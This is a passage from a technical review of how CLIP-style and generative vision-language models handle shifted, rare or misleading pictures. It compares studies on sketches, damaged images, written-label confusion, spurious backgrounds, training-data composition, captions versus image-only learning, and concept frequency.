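It is also unclear what the second test controls for. If a collection of web pictures contains many drawings, a test made from it will too, and a model's score on that test will already reflect how well it handles drawings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that pictures which are unusual for an ImageNet classifier may not be unusual for a model trained on the web. CLIP still scores 60% on sketches, against 25% for ResNet-101, but the evidence suggests that CLIP-style models do about as well on sketches as their accuracy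 on their own kind of data predicts. Broader data made more kinds of picture ordinary for these models, which supports the reduction view, but there is little sign that they gained an extra ability to handle pictures outside that data.

### Damaged pictures and misleading words

The seven sets in the table contain unaltered pictures. Wang, Jia and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. On this set and on Stylized ImageNet, CLIP models were less accurate than ImageNet classifiers with the same type of network. Averaged over artificial changes and adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes), the CLIP models scored 11.8 points lower.

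Part of that deficit existed before the pictures were damaged, because the CLIP version of ResNet-101 scores only 62.3% on ImageNet. Wang, Jia and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness as comparable to that of the standard models. So the result shows that CLIP's advantage doesn't extend to damaged pictures, not that CLIP is especially sensitive to damage. CLIP's developers had found a similar limit with handwritten digits. The model recognised 88% of them, fewer than a simple statistical classifier working directly on the pixels, and they found almost no similar pictures in its training data.

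Another test by Wang, Jia and colleagues shows a weakness in CLIP that older classifiers hardly have. They wrote the name of a wrong category in eight places on every photograph in ImageNet's validation set. An ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 68.7% correctly and gave the written name in only 0.03% of cases. The CLIP version of the same network classified only 22.6% correctly and gave the written name in 40% of cases. A classifier trained on labels alone never learns to connect letters in a picture with the name of a category, but a model trained on captions does, since many pictures on the web contain words that also appear in their captions. *From What to How* (2025) also found that CLIP was better than simple classifiers at ignoring misleading visual associations, but worse when pictures contained text or when a name such as "crane" had two meanings. These results are good evidence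 for the relocation view, since the new errors come from the link to language.

### Animals in the wrong place

Polar bears usually appear on snow in photographs, so a model might learn to recognise the snow instead of the bear. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests this with CounterAnimal, a dataset of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. It has 7,174 "easy" photographs with common backgrounds and 5,926 "hard" ones with less common but plausible backgrounds. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

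Every CLIP model tested did worse on the hard photographs, by 9 to 30 points. More data made little difference. Increasing the training set from 400 million pairs to 2 billion reduced a medium-sized model's drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Larger networks did better. Among models trained on the same 2 billion pairs, the drop was 24.2 points for the smallest and 10.6 for the largest. Carefully filtered data also helped.

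The benefit of size looks smaller in logits than in percentage points. The smallest of these models scored 72.9% on easy photographs and 48.7% on hard ones, while the largest scored 87.6% and 77.0%. The gap between easy and hard photographs was less than half as large for the largest model in percentage points, but in logits it shrank only from 1.04 to 0.75, a little over a quarter. The narrowing gap still fits the reduction view.

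Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP models did. But they used a CLIP model to pick the animals and backgrounds, and kept an animal only if that model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. They argue that this was necessary to find CLIP's own biases, and the drop does show up in CLIP models that played no part in the selection. The selection still favours the ImageNet classifiers, which is the reverse of the problem with ImageNet-A.

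Two studies also cast doubt on whether backgrounds cause most of the drop. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested whether the animal or its surroundings contributed more to each prediction by hiding parts of the picture from a CLIP model and measuring how much the picture's similarity to the predicted name changed. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background accounted for only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. On these figures, background-driven errors explain only about 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two groups. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and animals in the two groups may also have differed in pose. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models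 barely changed when the pictures were classified with a method that isolates the object.

Agarwal and colleagues' method may undercount the influence of backgrounds, though. A model might rely mostly on the animal, but the grass behind it could still change the model's answer from "jaguar" to "cheetah". Their second experiment suggests that backgrounds matter more than their error count implies. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but some categories hardly changed and others lost more than 50 points. Editing can distort the object or leave traces, so some of this loss may not be due to the setting.

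### Newer tests

Jia and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on ImageNet-A and on pictures with misleading text. They also used an image generator to make pictures of ten kinds of animal from descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", adjusting the descriptions to produce as many errors as possible. CLIP models averaged only about 38% on these. Versions of CLIP with extra training against tiny pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP on some of the tests. SigLIP 2, a newer contrastive model, did best overall.

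Generative multimodal models also lose accuracy on difficult pictures. For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 yes-or-no items on whether an everyday photograph or street scene contains a certain kind of object. Each item has a positive and a negative form, so a model gains nothing by habitually answering "yes". They used two contrastive scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find objects that matched their names poorly, mostly because the objects were marginal to the scene or looked unusual. They put items flagged by one scoring model in a moderate set and items flagged by both in a hard set.

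| Model | Ordinary items | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. All ten models that Lin and colleagues tested scored 22 to 33 points lower on the hard set than on ordinary items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard set by about 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary items from 92.0% to 78.1%.

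The categories in OODBench are common, so the drop in accuracy might only mean that small or half-hidden objects are difficult. Lin and colleagues argue that the items lie outside the models' training distribution, but for closed models they infer this from the drop itself, which the difficulty of the objects could also explain. The ordinary items also came from random pairings of pictures and categories, so they aren't easier photographs of the same objects.

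ImageNet-A, CounterAnimal, OODBench and the generated animals were all built by using the weaknesses of existing models to decide which pictures to include. A test built like this will show a gap however good models become, as long as its makers can still find some failures. So a gap that closes on an old test and reopens on a new one is only weak evidence that hard cases are as common as before. A random sample of pictures that people take would be more informative, because one could count how often models fail on it from year to year. The test with written names is stronger evidence because it used every validation photograph, although someone had to write on them.

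### How the form of the answer changes the score

With generative models, the score also depends a great deal on the format of the question. Kisel and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify the same 625 ImageNet photographs in several ways. With four possible answers, three of them random, it chose the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time. This fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were categories that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when the question listed all 1,000 category names. The spread of 25 points is about as large as the drops in OODBench.

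Even when given the full list of category names, GPT-4o gave a name that wasn't on it for 5.3% of the pictures, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8%. Earlier studies counted these answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead assigned each one to the nearest listed name, as they did with free answers. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7% and GPT-4o's by only one point. Earlier work had searched free answers for the exact category name and concluded that models do worse without a list. When Kisel and colleagues used the nearest name, two of the four models they tested both with and without a list did better without one.

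Mapping answers to the list also has drawbacks. GPT-4o called one bird a seagull, which isn't an ImageNet category, while the annotators had labelled it an albatross. The procedure must match "seagull" to a name on the list, and whether the answer then counts as right depends on the text encoder. The models also gave off-list answers more often when no ImageNet category fitted the picture. GPT-4o did so for 16.4% of such pictures, against 4.0% of pictures with exactly one correct label. An off-list answer may therefore indicate that the list is inadequate, and mapping it back to the list discards that information.

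Errors in the test labels also affect the comparison. With the corrected labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4% while the best ImageNet-trained classifier stayed at about 90%, so the old labels had caused nearly half of the gap between them. Kisel and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their results don't show whether the answer format also changes how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift. The generative models in their study and in OODBench are also older than the current generation, which may well lose less accuracy. Kisel and colleagues chose GPT-4o over GPT-5 because they had technical problems accessing the newer model.

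### Familiar things in new conditions

In all these comparisons, the categories are fixed and people have already settled the answers. Nobody would dispute, for example, that the polar bear on grass is a polar bear. People recognise about 90% of the pictures in ImageNet-A, according to Jia and colleagues. CounterAnimal excludes photographs that could belong to more than one category, and Lin and colleagues dropped labels that seemed ambiguous. These exclusions are sensible for a test of accuracy, but they remove the pictures that people would disagree about. The tests therefore show how well a model recognises familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, and a high score doesn't show how it would classify Waismann's giant cat or a vessel halfway between a cup and a bowl.

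Comparing trained models also does not show what causes their differences. CLIP and ResNet-101 differ in the number and variety of their training images, whether they learned from captions or labels, the type and size of their networks, and the loss they minimise. Any of these could explain the gap between 25% and 60% accuracy on sketches.

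## Training experiments that separate the data from the captions

To find out which of these differences gives CLIP its advantage, researchers have to train new models that differ in only one respect. For example, they can train two copies of the same network on the same pictures, one with captions and one with labels. If the copy trained with captions does better on sketches, the captions are responsible. Because training is expensive, most of these experiments use between half a million and a few tens of millions of pictures, and the resulting models are much less accurate than CLIP.

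### Five possible causes

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's lead on shifted pictures: the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, the training captions, the written prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. CLIP's developers had already found that the type and size of the network did not affect CLIP's effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted pictures exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

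Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both a label and a genuine caption so that they could vary the captions alone. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. They used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training photographs, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. One photograph labeled "rocking chair" was titled "Silent Rocker". The recovered text contains the name of the ImageNet category for 94% of the photographs.

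They trained a CLIP model on these pictures and texts, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same pictures and their labels. When plotted by accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images, both fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the original CLIP's effective robustness. Starting from CLIP's own trained text encoder made the new model more accurate but did not increase its effective robustness. So when the pictures were the same, training on captions did not make a model more robust than training on labels.

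Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments for the effect of training set size. Those experiments showed that training on a random part of a dataset lowers ordinary and shifted accuracy together, along the same line. A larger sample of the same kind of pictures makes a model better at sketches, but only by as much as its better ordinary accuracy predicts.

Prompts didn't explain CLIP's lead either. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of category names and sentences, including sentences made of random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because guesses are equally bad on both kinds of picture and so narrow the gap in accuracy between them. Models trained with several contrastive methods on ImageNet pictures without text showed little or no effective robustness, which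 counts against the loss function as a cause.

The remaining possible explanation was the kinds of pictures in the training data. Fang and colleagues tested this with 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, a Flickr collection. CLIP models trained on YFCC do show effective robustness. The team first trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one picture, such as different crops. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet category names and trained the network as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures (11%) whose captions named exactly one category. They used the captions only to supply these labels. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all 15 million captioned pictures, and its effective robustness was similar.

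Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution matters most and that language helps indirectly, because captions let people assemble a varied collection without labelling it consistently. The experiments support this for the usual test sets. But the pictures in ImageNet-Captions all belong to ImageNet categories, and nearly all its texts name the category, so it can't test the reduction view's claim that captions help a model with things that no list of categories includes. Shi and colleagues found that most of the YFCC models' effective robustness disappeared when they used a second standard test, which suggests that varied training pictures help mainly on tests that resemble some of them.

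### Mixing sources

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, different collections should help with different tests. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public sources with 5 to 15 million pairs each, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. On ImageNetV2, whose new photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, models from all six sources showed the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new photographs. The best source varied across the other tests. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's oddly posed household objects.

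Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. On each test, the line for these models lay between the lines for the two sources. It stayed between them when the mixture used all 30 million pairs, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. The reduction view suggests that a mixture should instead combine the sources' strengths, since each source covers cases that the others lack.

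They also averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, and the averaged model fell on the same line as a model trained on the mixture. At this scale, then, training one model on both sources gave about as much robustness as averaging two separate models, with no sign that the single model had combined what it learned from each source. The result concerns robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy, so a larger mixture may still be more accurate on every test. But it does count against the idea that variety in training data is valuable regardless of what it consists of.

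### Removing look-alikes and removing a style

Some of the web pictures in LAION closely resemble the test pictures. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION's 400-million-pair version, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that a LAION-trained CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in LAION and 35% of those whose closest match was distant.

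To find out how much such look-alikes matter, they removed them and trained CLIP again. They started with 199 million LAION pairs that remained after removing repeats, and added the ImageNet training photographs. For each test picture $t$, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet and then deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was more similar still:

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

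Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a CLIP image encoder gives the two pictures. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a drawing of a goldfinch has a similarity of 0.55, every LAION picture whose similarity to the drawing is above 0.55 is removed. The remaining training set is no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is.

Deleting the 8.3 million training pictures that resembled ImageNet-Sketch images lowered accuracy on that test from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, deleting 5.7 million pictures lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The change on the other four tests was negligible. Classifiers trained on ImageNet that match the pruned model's ordinary accuracy of 68% would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so the pruned model still led by about 30 points. Because a CLIP encoder judged the resemblance, as in the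 overlap test by Wang, Jia and colleagues, the deletion probably removed more than duplicates, which makes the small loss more impressive.

The result seems to favour reduction, since the model recognised sketches without any close match in its training data. But the researchers pointed out that sketches of other things remained in the data. They did not try to remove all sketches, because they couldn't say whether the category should include borderline cases such as tattoos, or a small drawing on an object in an ordinary photograph.

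A largely overlapping team later found a practical way around this. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural pictures kept fine surface texture, renditions had flat or simplified texture, and collages and pictures that were mostly text counted as ambiguous. The team trained classifiers on these labels and accepted only pictures classified with very high confidence. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, and left out nearly two thirds of the collection. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, since some rendition sets contained photographs, and then trained CLIP models on training sets of equal size.

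| Training set (57 million pairs) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them and did slightly better on photographs. The loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of the original CLIP.

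The two experiments are compatible because they removed different images. The later team ran its classifiers on the pruned dataset from 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of the pictures, about 11 million, were renditions. The pruning had removed the drawings most like the test drawings, but the model still learned from millions of others and from many photographs of the objects in the test. LAION-Natural contained photographs of those objects but almost no drawings.

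The second experiment matters more for choosing between reduction and relocation. It suggests that drawings are an easy case for web-trained models mostly because the web is full of drawings, and both views predict that covered cases get easier. Still, 17.8% is far above guessing. Stray drawings may explain some of that, since checks found that 2% to 5% of the pictures the classifier labeled natural were not, which would be one to three million pictures. Another result gives the reduction view some support, because ordinary data made the new style easier to learn. When the team added renditions step by step, models that had started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

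### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

The pruned model may have succeeded by combining what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about drawing from sketches of other things. The argument for reduction depends on this kind of combination, as in recognizing a zebra from "horse" and "stripes". Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which categories appeared in which style.

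They started with ImageNet-Captions and other, mostly photographic, collections and added pictures from DomainNet, which has sketches, clip art, paintings, infographics and "quickdraw" doodles of the same categories. They set aside some categories and always tested on those, in one chosen style. All the models learned the test categories from photographs, and only the last model in the table below also learned from sketches of them.

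| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches of the test categories |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of categories missing from the test's answer list | 36.9% |
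| Sketches of the test categories included | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles, none of them sketches, helped a great deal. Surprisingly, adding sketches of other DomainNet categories slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show, for example, cats, chairs and lamps, a model can learn that a sketch is always one of those, and it will then call a sketched dog a cat. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of categories that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose by 8.8 points. The best of these models closed about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the test categories.

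So CLIP models can recombine a familiar object and a familiar style to some extent, depending on what else is in the data. They almost completely failed to do this with crude quickdraw doodles. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles in categories it had seen as doodles in training, but 1.7% in the others. Captions such as "a quickdraw of a dog" might have taught the model to separate doodles from other pictures, so Kempf and colleagues removed the style names from the captions. This moved the final vectors for doodles and other pictures closer together, but accuracy on the unseen doodle categories fell to 0.7%. Doodles and other pictures still activated largely different sets of neurons. The model had apparently learned to recognise particular doodles separately from other pictures, which didn't help it recognise doodles from other categories.

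Kempf and colleagues think recombination may also explain why pruning hurt CLIP so little, since the pruned data resembles their setting with many styles and sketches of other things, but they say confirming this needs further work. Their training sets had between half a million and 10 million pictures, so recombination might work better at web scale. However, the doodles show that learning both the object and the style is sometimes not enough.

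### What captions add

Captions may still help. In the experiments by Kempf and colleagues, ordinary classifiers also improved when the training data covered more styles, but CLIP models were consistently ahead. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions are the reason, though they did not test this by varying the captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding guidance from a language model to the training of an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0%. But accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a standard test, also rose from 58.7% to 65.6%, so better accuracy on ordinary images could account for much of the gain on ImageNet-R.

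Captions might also give a model a more useful internal description of pictures, which would raise its accuracy on many tasks without increasing its effective robustness. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* by comparing CLIP with SimCLR. The two methods use nearly the same loss, except that SimCLR matches a picture with an altered copy of itself and CLIP matches it with a caption. They trained both on the same pictures, froze each image network, fitted a simple classifier to its vectors for each of 12 other recognition tasks, and averaged the scores.

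On COCO, a set of about 120,000 pictures with careful descriptions by paid annotators, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. Each COCO picture has five captions, and when CLIP was trained on a different one each time, its average rose to 61.3%. On 100,000 Flickr pictures with their original titles, CLIP averaged only 34.7%, against 55.5% for SimCLR. Flickr users seldom describe what is visible in a photograph. When a captioning model wrote new descriptions for the same pictures, CLIP averaged 54.8% with one per picture and 58.8% with five. With more than about 500,000 Flickr pictures, CLIP did better than SimCLR even with the original titles, and SimCLR did not catch up when given more pictures.

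When Fang and colleagues replaced the Flickr texts in ImageNet-Captions with sentences like "A photo of a rocking chair", their CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 50.5%. Captions do worst when the dataset is small and its texts vary a lot, as in this case, which explains the odd result.

Santurkar and colleagues also wrote artificial captions for COCO from its object labels. Training on captions that mentioned every object and always used the same word for it gave 59.2%, better than training on single human captions. The score fell to 56.6% when the captions used a random synonym each time and left some objects out. Consistent naming therefore helps a contrastive model recognise objects. But web captions are useful for borderline cases because people name the same thing differently, so making the wording consistent could raise benchmark scores while removing the evidence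 of where speakers disagree.

### Image-only models at larger scale

More recent comparisons use methods from the DINO family, which, like SimCLR, learn from images without captions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP and a DINO image encoder with the same architecture on the same 10 million web pictures, then fitted simple classifiers to the frozen encoders' output vectors.

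| Test | With captions (CLIP) | Pictures only (DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions made no difference to general recognition or to accuracy under the mild shift of ImageNetV2, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. But they helped a lot with makes of car and species of bird. Two similar saloon cars differ in a few small details, and a method that compares a picture only with altered versions of itself gets little training signal to pick out the ones that separate the models, while a caption that names the model provides that signal. This explanation doesn't fit flowers, where DINO was slightly ahead, perhaps because flower species differ more in colour and shape. When Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model and asked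 questions about pictures, the CLIP version was better at reading text in the picture (47.5% against 40.0%) and about equally good otherwise.

So captions seem to help models make the distinctions that captions describe. This supports the reduction view for categories that people already distinguish and write about, but not for a new kind of vessel that no caption has named.

Some of the advantage may also depend on scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and image-only models on the same 2 billion web pictures, with networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They then connected each frozen encoder to the same language model to answer questions about pictures. CLIP largely stopped improving above 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook it on average at 5 billion. Santurkar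 and colleagues had found the reverse at up to 2 million pictures, where extra data barely helped SimCLR.

Even reading text in pictures did not require captions. At 2 billion parameters, CLIP scored 36.1% on questions about charts and written text, while the image-only model scored 26.8%. Fan and colleagues then trained the image-only model on only the 1.3% of pictures that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training equal. This model scored 40.4% on the same questions, and its average over all question types was 53.7%, slightly above CLIP's 53.0%. As in the experiments with drawings, the kinds of picture in the training data mattered more than the training method.

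These image-only models can't classify a picture from category names alone, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. They have no text encoder, so someone must connect them to words afterwards, with labelled examples or a language model. Their good results on questions therefore show that a model can learn to describe pictures internally without captions, but not that it can apply names without language. Captions also influenced the training data, because the 2 billion pictures came from MetaCLIP, a public reconstruction of CLIP's data that selects pictures by the words in their captions.

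Image-only training also includes some language, as writing on signs, packaging and screens. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, printed 1,481 words and names and 80 made-up words on photographs and examined the vectors that image models gave them, after subtracting the effect of the background. In the two largest DINOv3 models, trained only on images, a country's capital was among its ten nearest neighbours 60% of the time, compared with 55% for a medium-sized CLIP model. In older image-only models, it almost never was. The DINOv3 models placed synonyms together less often, in 6% and 10% of cases, compared with 20% for CLIP.

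Gjølbye and colleagues also found that the vector for a printed name tended to point in the same direction as the average vector for photographs of the thing it names, although no caption had linked the two. In a photograph of a tiger beside a zoo sign, the sign may act as a caption. Deleting captions leaves the words inside the pictures, so it is hard to be sure that a model was never trained on a thing together with its name.

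## How often a category appeared in training

CLIP-style models handle drawings well mostly because the web is full of drawings. Likewise, a model may recognise goldfish simply because thousands of people have posted captioned pictures of them. Where the training data is public, researchers can check this by counting the training pairs in which a category appears (its concept frequency) and comparing that count with the accuracy on that category of a model trained on those pairs.

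### Counting a concept

Nobody has labelled these pairs by category, so the simplest method is to search the captions. A search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, and it misses captions that say "Panthera tigris". In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) used language models to address both problems. They asked ChatGPT for the common ways of referring to each category, collected every LAION caption that contained one of them, and had Llama 2 judge whether each caption meant the category as defined. The definitions had to separate different meanings of the same name, such as Samoyed the dog breed and Samoyed the Siberian people. The captions of LAION's 400-million-pair version take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for the full dataset, so searching captions means processing much less data, but it misses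 things that a picture shows and its caption leaves out.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched the pictures as well as the captions. They indexed the captions by the dictionary form of each word, and a caption matched a name of several words only if it contained all of them. For the pictures, they used RAM++, a model that estimates the probability that each concept on a list appears in an image, and counted a concept as present if the estimate was above 0.7. Their main measure was the number of pairs found by both searches. If 5,000 captions mention a ladle, 3,000 pictures show one, and 1,200 pairs do both, the matched frequency of "ladle" is 1,200.

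In YFCC, the Flickr collection, 36% of the pictures shared no concept with their captions, compared with 5% in LAION-400M. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each by hand, they got similar figures of 40.5% and 7%.

The counts are rough, especially for rare things. Udandarao and colleagues chose a high threshold of 0.7 to avoid false matches, knowing that it would miss some true ones. RAM++ is also a trained model, and it may well be worst at recognising the rare categories it is used to count.

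### The log-linear trend

Udandarao and colleagues counted 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets in five training datasets of very different sizes, the largest with about 400 million pairs. They then tested 34 models trained on these datasets, 10 of them CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the frequency of a concept was multiplied by a constant factor. The image generators showed a similar but weaker trend in the ratings of their pictures. As a formula, the accuracy $A$ on a concept with frequency $f$ is about

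$$A(f) = a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $b$ is the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in frequency.

Suppose $b$ is 6 and a model recognises a category with 100 training pairs 50% of the time. With 1,000 pairs it would reach 56%, with 10,000 pairs 62%, and with 100,000 pairs 68%. The first gain of 6 points takes 900 extra pairs, the second 9,000, and the third 90,000. The "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth in the number of pairs needed for each equal gain. Doubling the number of pairs adds only 1.8 points at any stage. To reach 80%, the category would need 10 million pairs, or one in every forty in a dataset of 400 million.

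If the whole dataset grows tenfold with the same mix of subjects, the formula predicts that accuracy will rise by 6 points in every category, so rare categories will stay just as far behind common ones. The trend must eventually level off because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and common categories will reach that limit first.

Actual averages for three of the CLIP models follow the line only loosely:

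| Training data and network | 0 pairs found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs), ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| LAION-400M, small (ViT-B/32) | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| LAION-400M, large (ViT-L/14) | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

The small LAION model gained 4, then 5, then 9 points over the three tenfold steps from 1–10 pairs to 1,000–10,000 pairs, an average of about 6 points per step.

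Frequent concepts may also have more pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could produce the trend by itself. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with a model trained on LAION after the 50 million pictures most similar to ImageNet's test pictures had been removed. Similar pruning had only slightly reduced CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Here accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. It also appeared in a model trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. These controls rule out the simplest explanations, but not the possibility that rare categories are harder to tell apart. Many of the rarest concepts were bird species, snakes and aircraft models, which would be difficult to classify even with plenty of pictures.

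### Concepts with no pairs found

The column for zero pairs matters most for the dispute over new categories, but it is the hardest to interpret. Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with zero pairs out of their main plots because a count of zero may be a mistake. They say in an appendix that accuracy is significantly lower for these concepts. This is true for the models trained on small datasets, but the LAION models did about as well with no pairs as with 1 to 10.

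One explanation is that the search missed some pairs. It found none for the red-necked grebe, a species of water bird, though 400 million captioned web pictures very likely include a labelled photograph of one. Another explanation is that the model used related knowledge, such as what other grebes look like. This would support the reduction view, but counting pairs can't distinguish the two explanations. To do that, researchers have to deliberately keep the names out of the training data.

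### Testing the rarest categories

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as "eggnog", "letter opener" and "tropical kingbird". It has about 130,000 pictures. They collected only pictures from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data, and they checked the labels by hand.

All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on the rare concepts than on ImageNet. The paper describes the drops as up to 20 points, but the scores it lists show gaps of about 12 to 37 points. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. The best model, a large network trained on strictly filtered data, scored 83.4% and 71.9%.

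So the gap narrows as models improve, and part of that improvement comes from more data. Training the large network from the table on LAION's 2 billion pairs instead of its 400 million raised its score on rare concepts from 46.6% to 51.0%. That is close to the gain of about 4 points predicted for a fivefold increase at about 6 points per tenfold, although the small network gained 9. Filtering had a larger effect. The same large network scored 63.0% after training on DataComp-1B, a smaller collection whose makers had removed many pairs with captions that did not match the picture.

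A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't show that raising a category's frequency would raise its accuracy. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, tested this by changing how often a CLIP model trained on rare kinds of picture. They sorted the training pictures into 50,000 clusters by visual similarity, then drew from a cluster of $c_i$ pictures in proportion to $c_i^{\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary random sampling, and $\alpha = 0$ draws the same number from every cluster. They used $\alpha = 0.2$, so a cluster 1,000 times the size of another supplies only about four times as many examples, since $1000^{0.2} \approx 4$.

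With the same amount of training, this raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 36.2% to 46.5%, and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%. Random sampling and the new method drew on the same collection, so frequency was very probably the cause. The method only repeated existing rare pictures, so some of the weakness on rare categories came from too little practice on pictures already in the data. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar approach with concept labels attached to each of 128 million pairs, and reports gains of up to 7% on ImageNet.

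Developers don't always want this kind of balance. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), most real-world entities are rare, and the developers of this family of generative models sampled prominent entities more heavily to give the model enough to learn from. They included less prominent ones "in smaller proportions". If generative models also do worse on things that appear less often in training, they will stay weaker on rare things partly by design.

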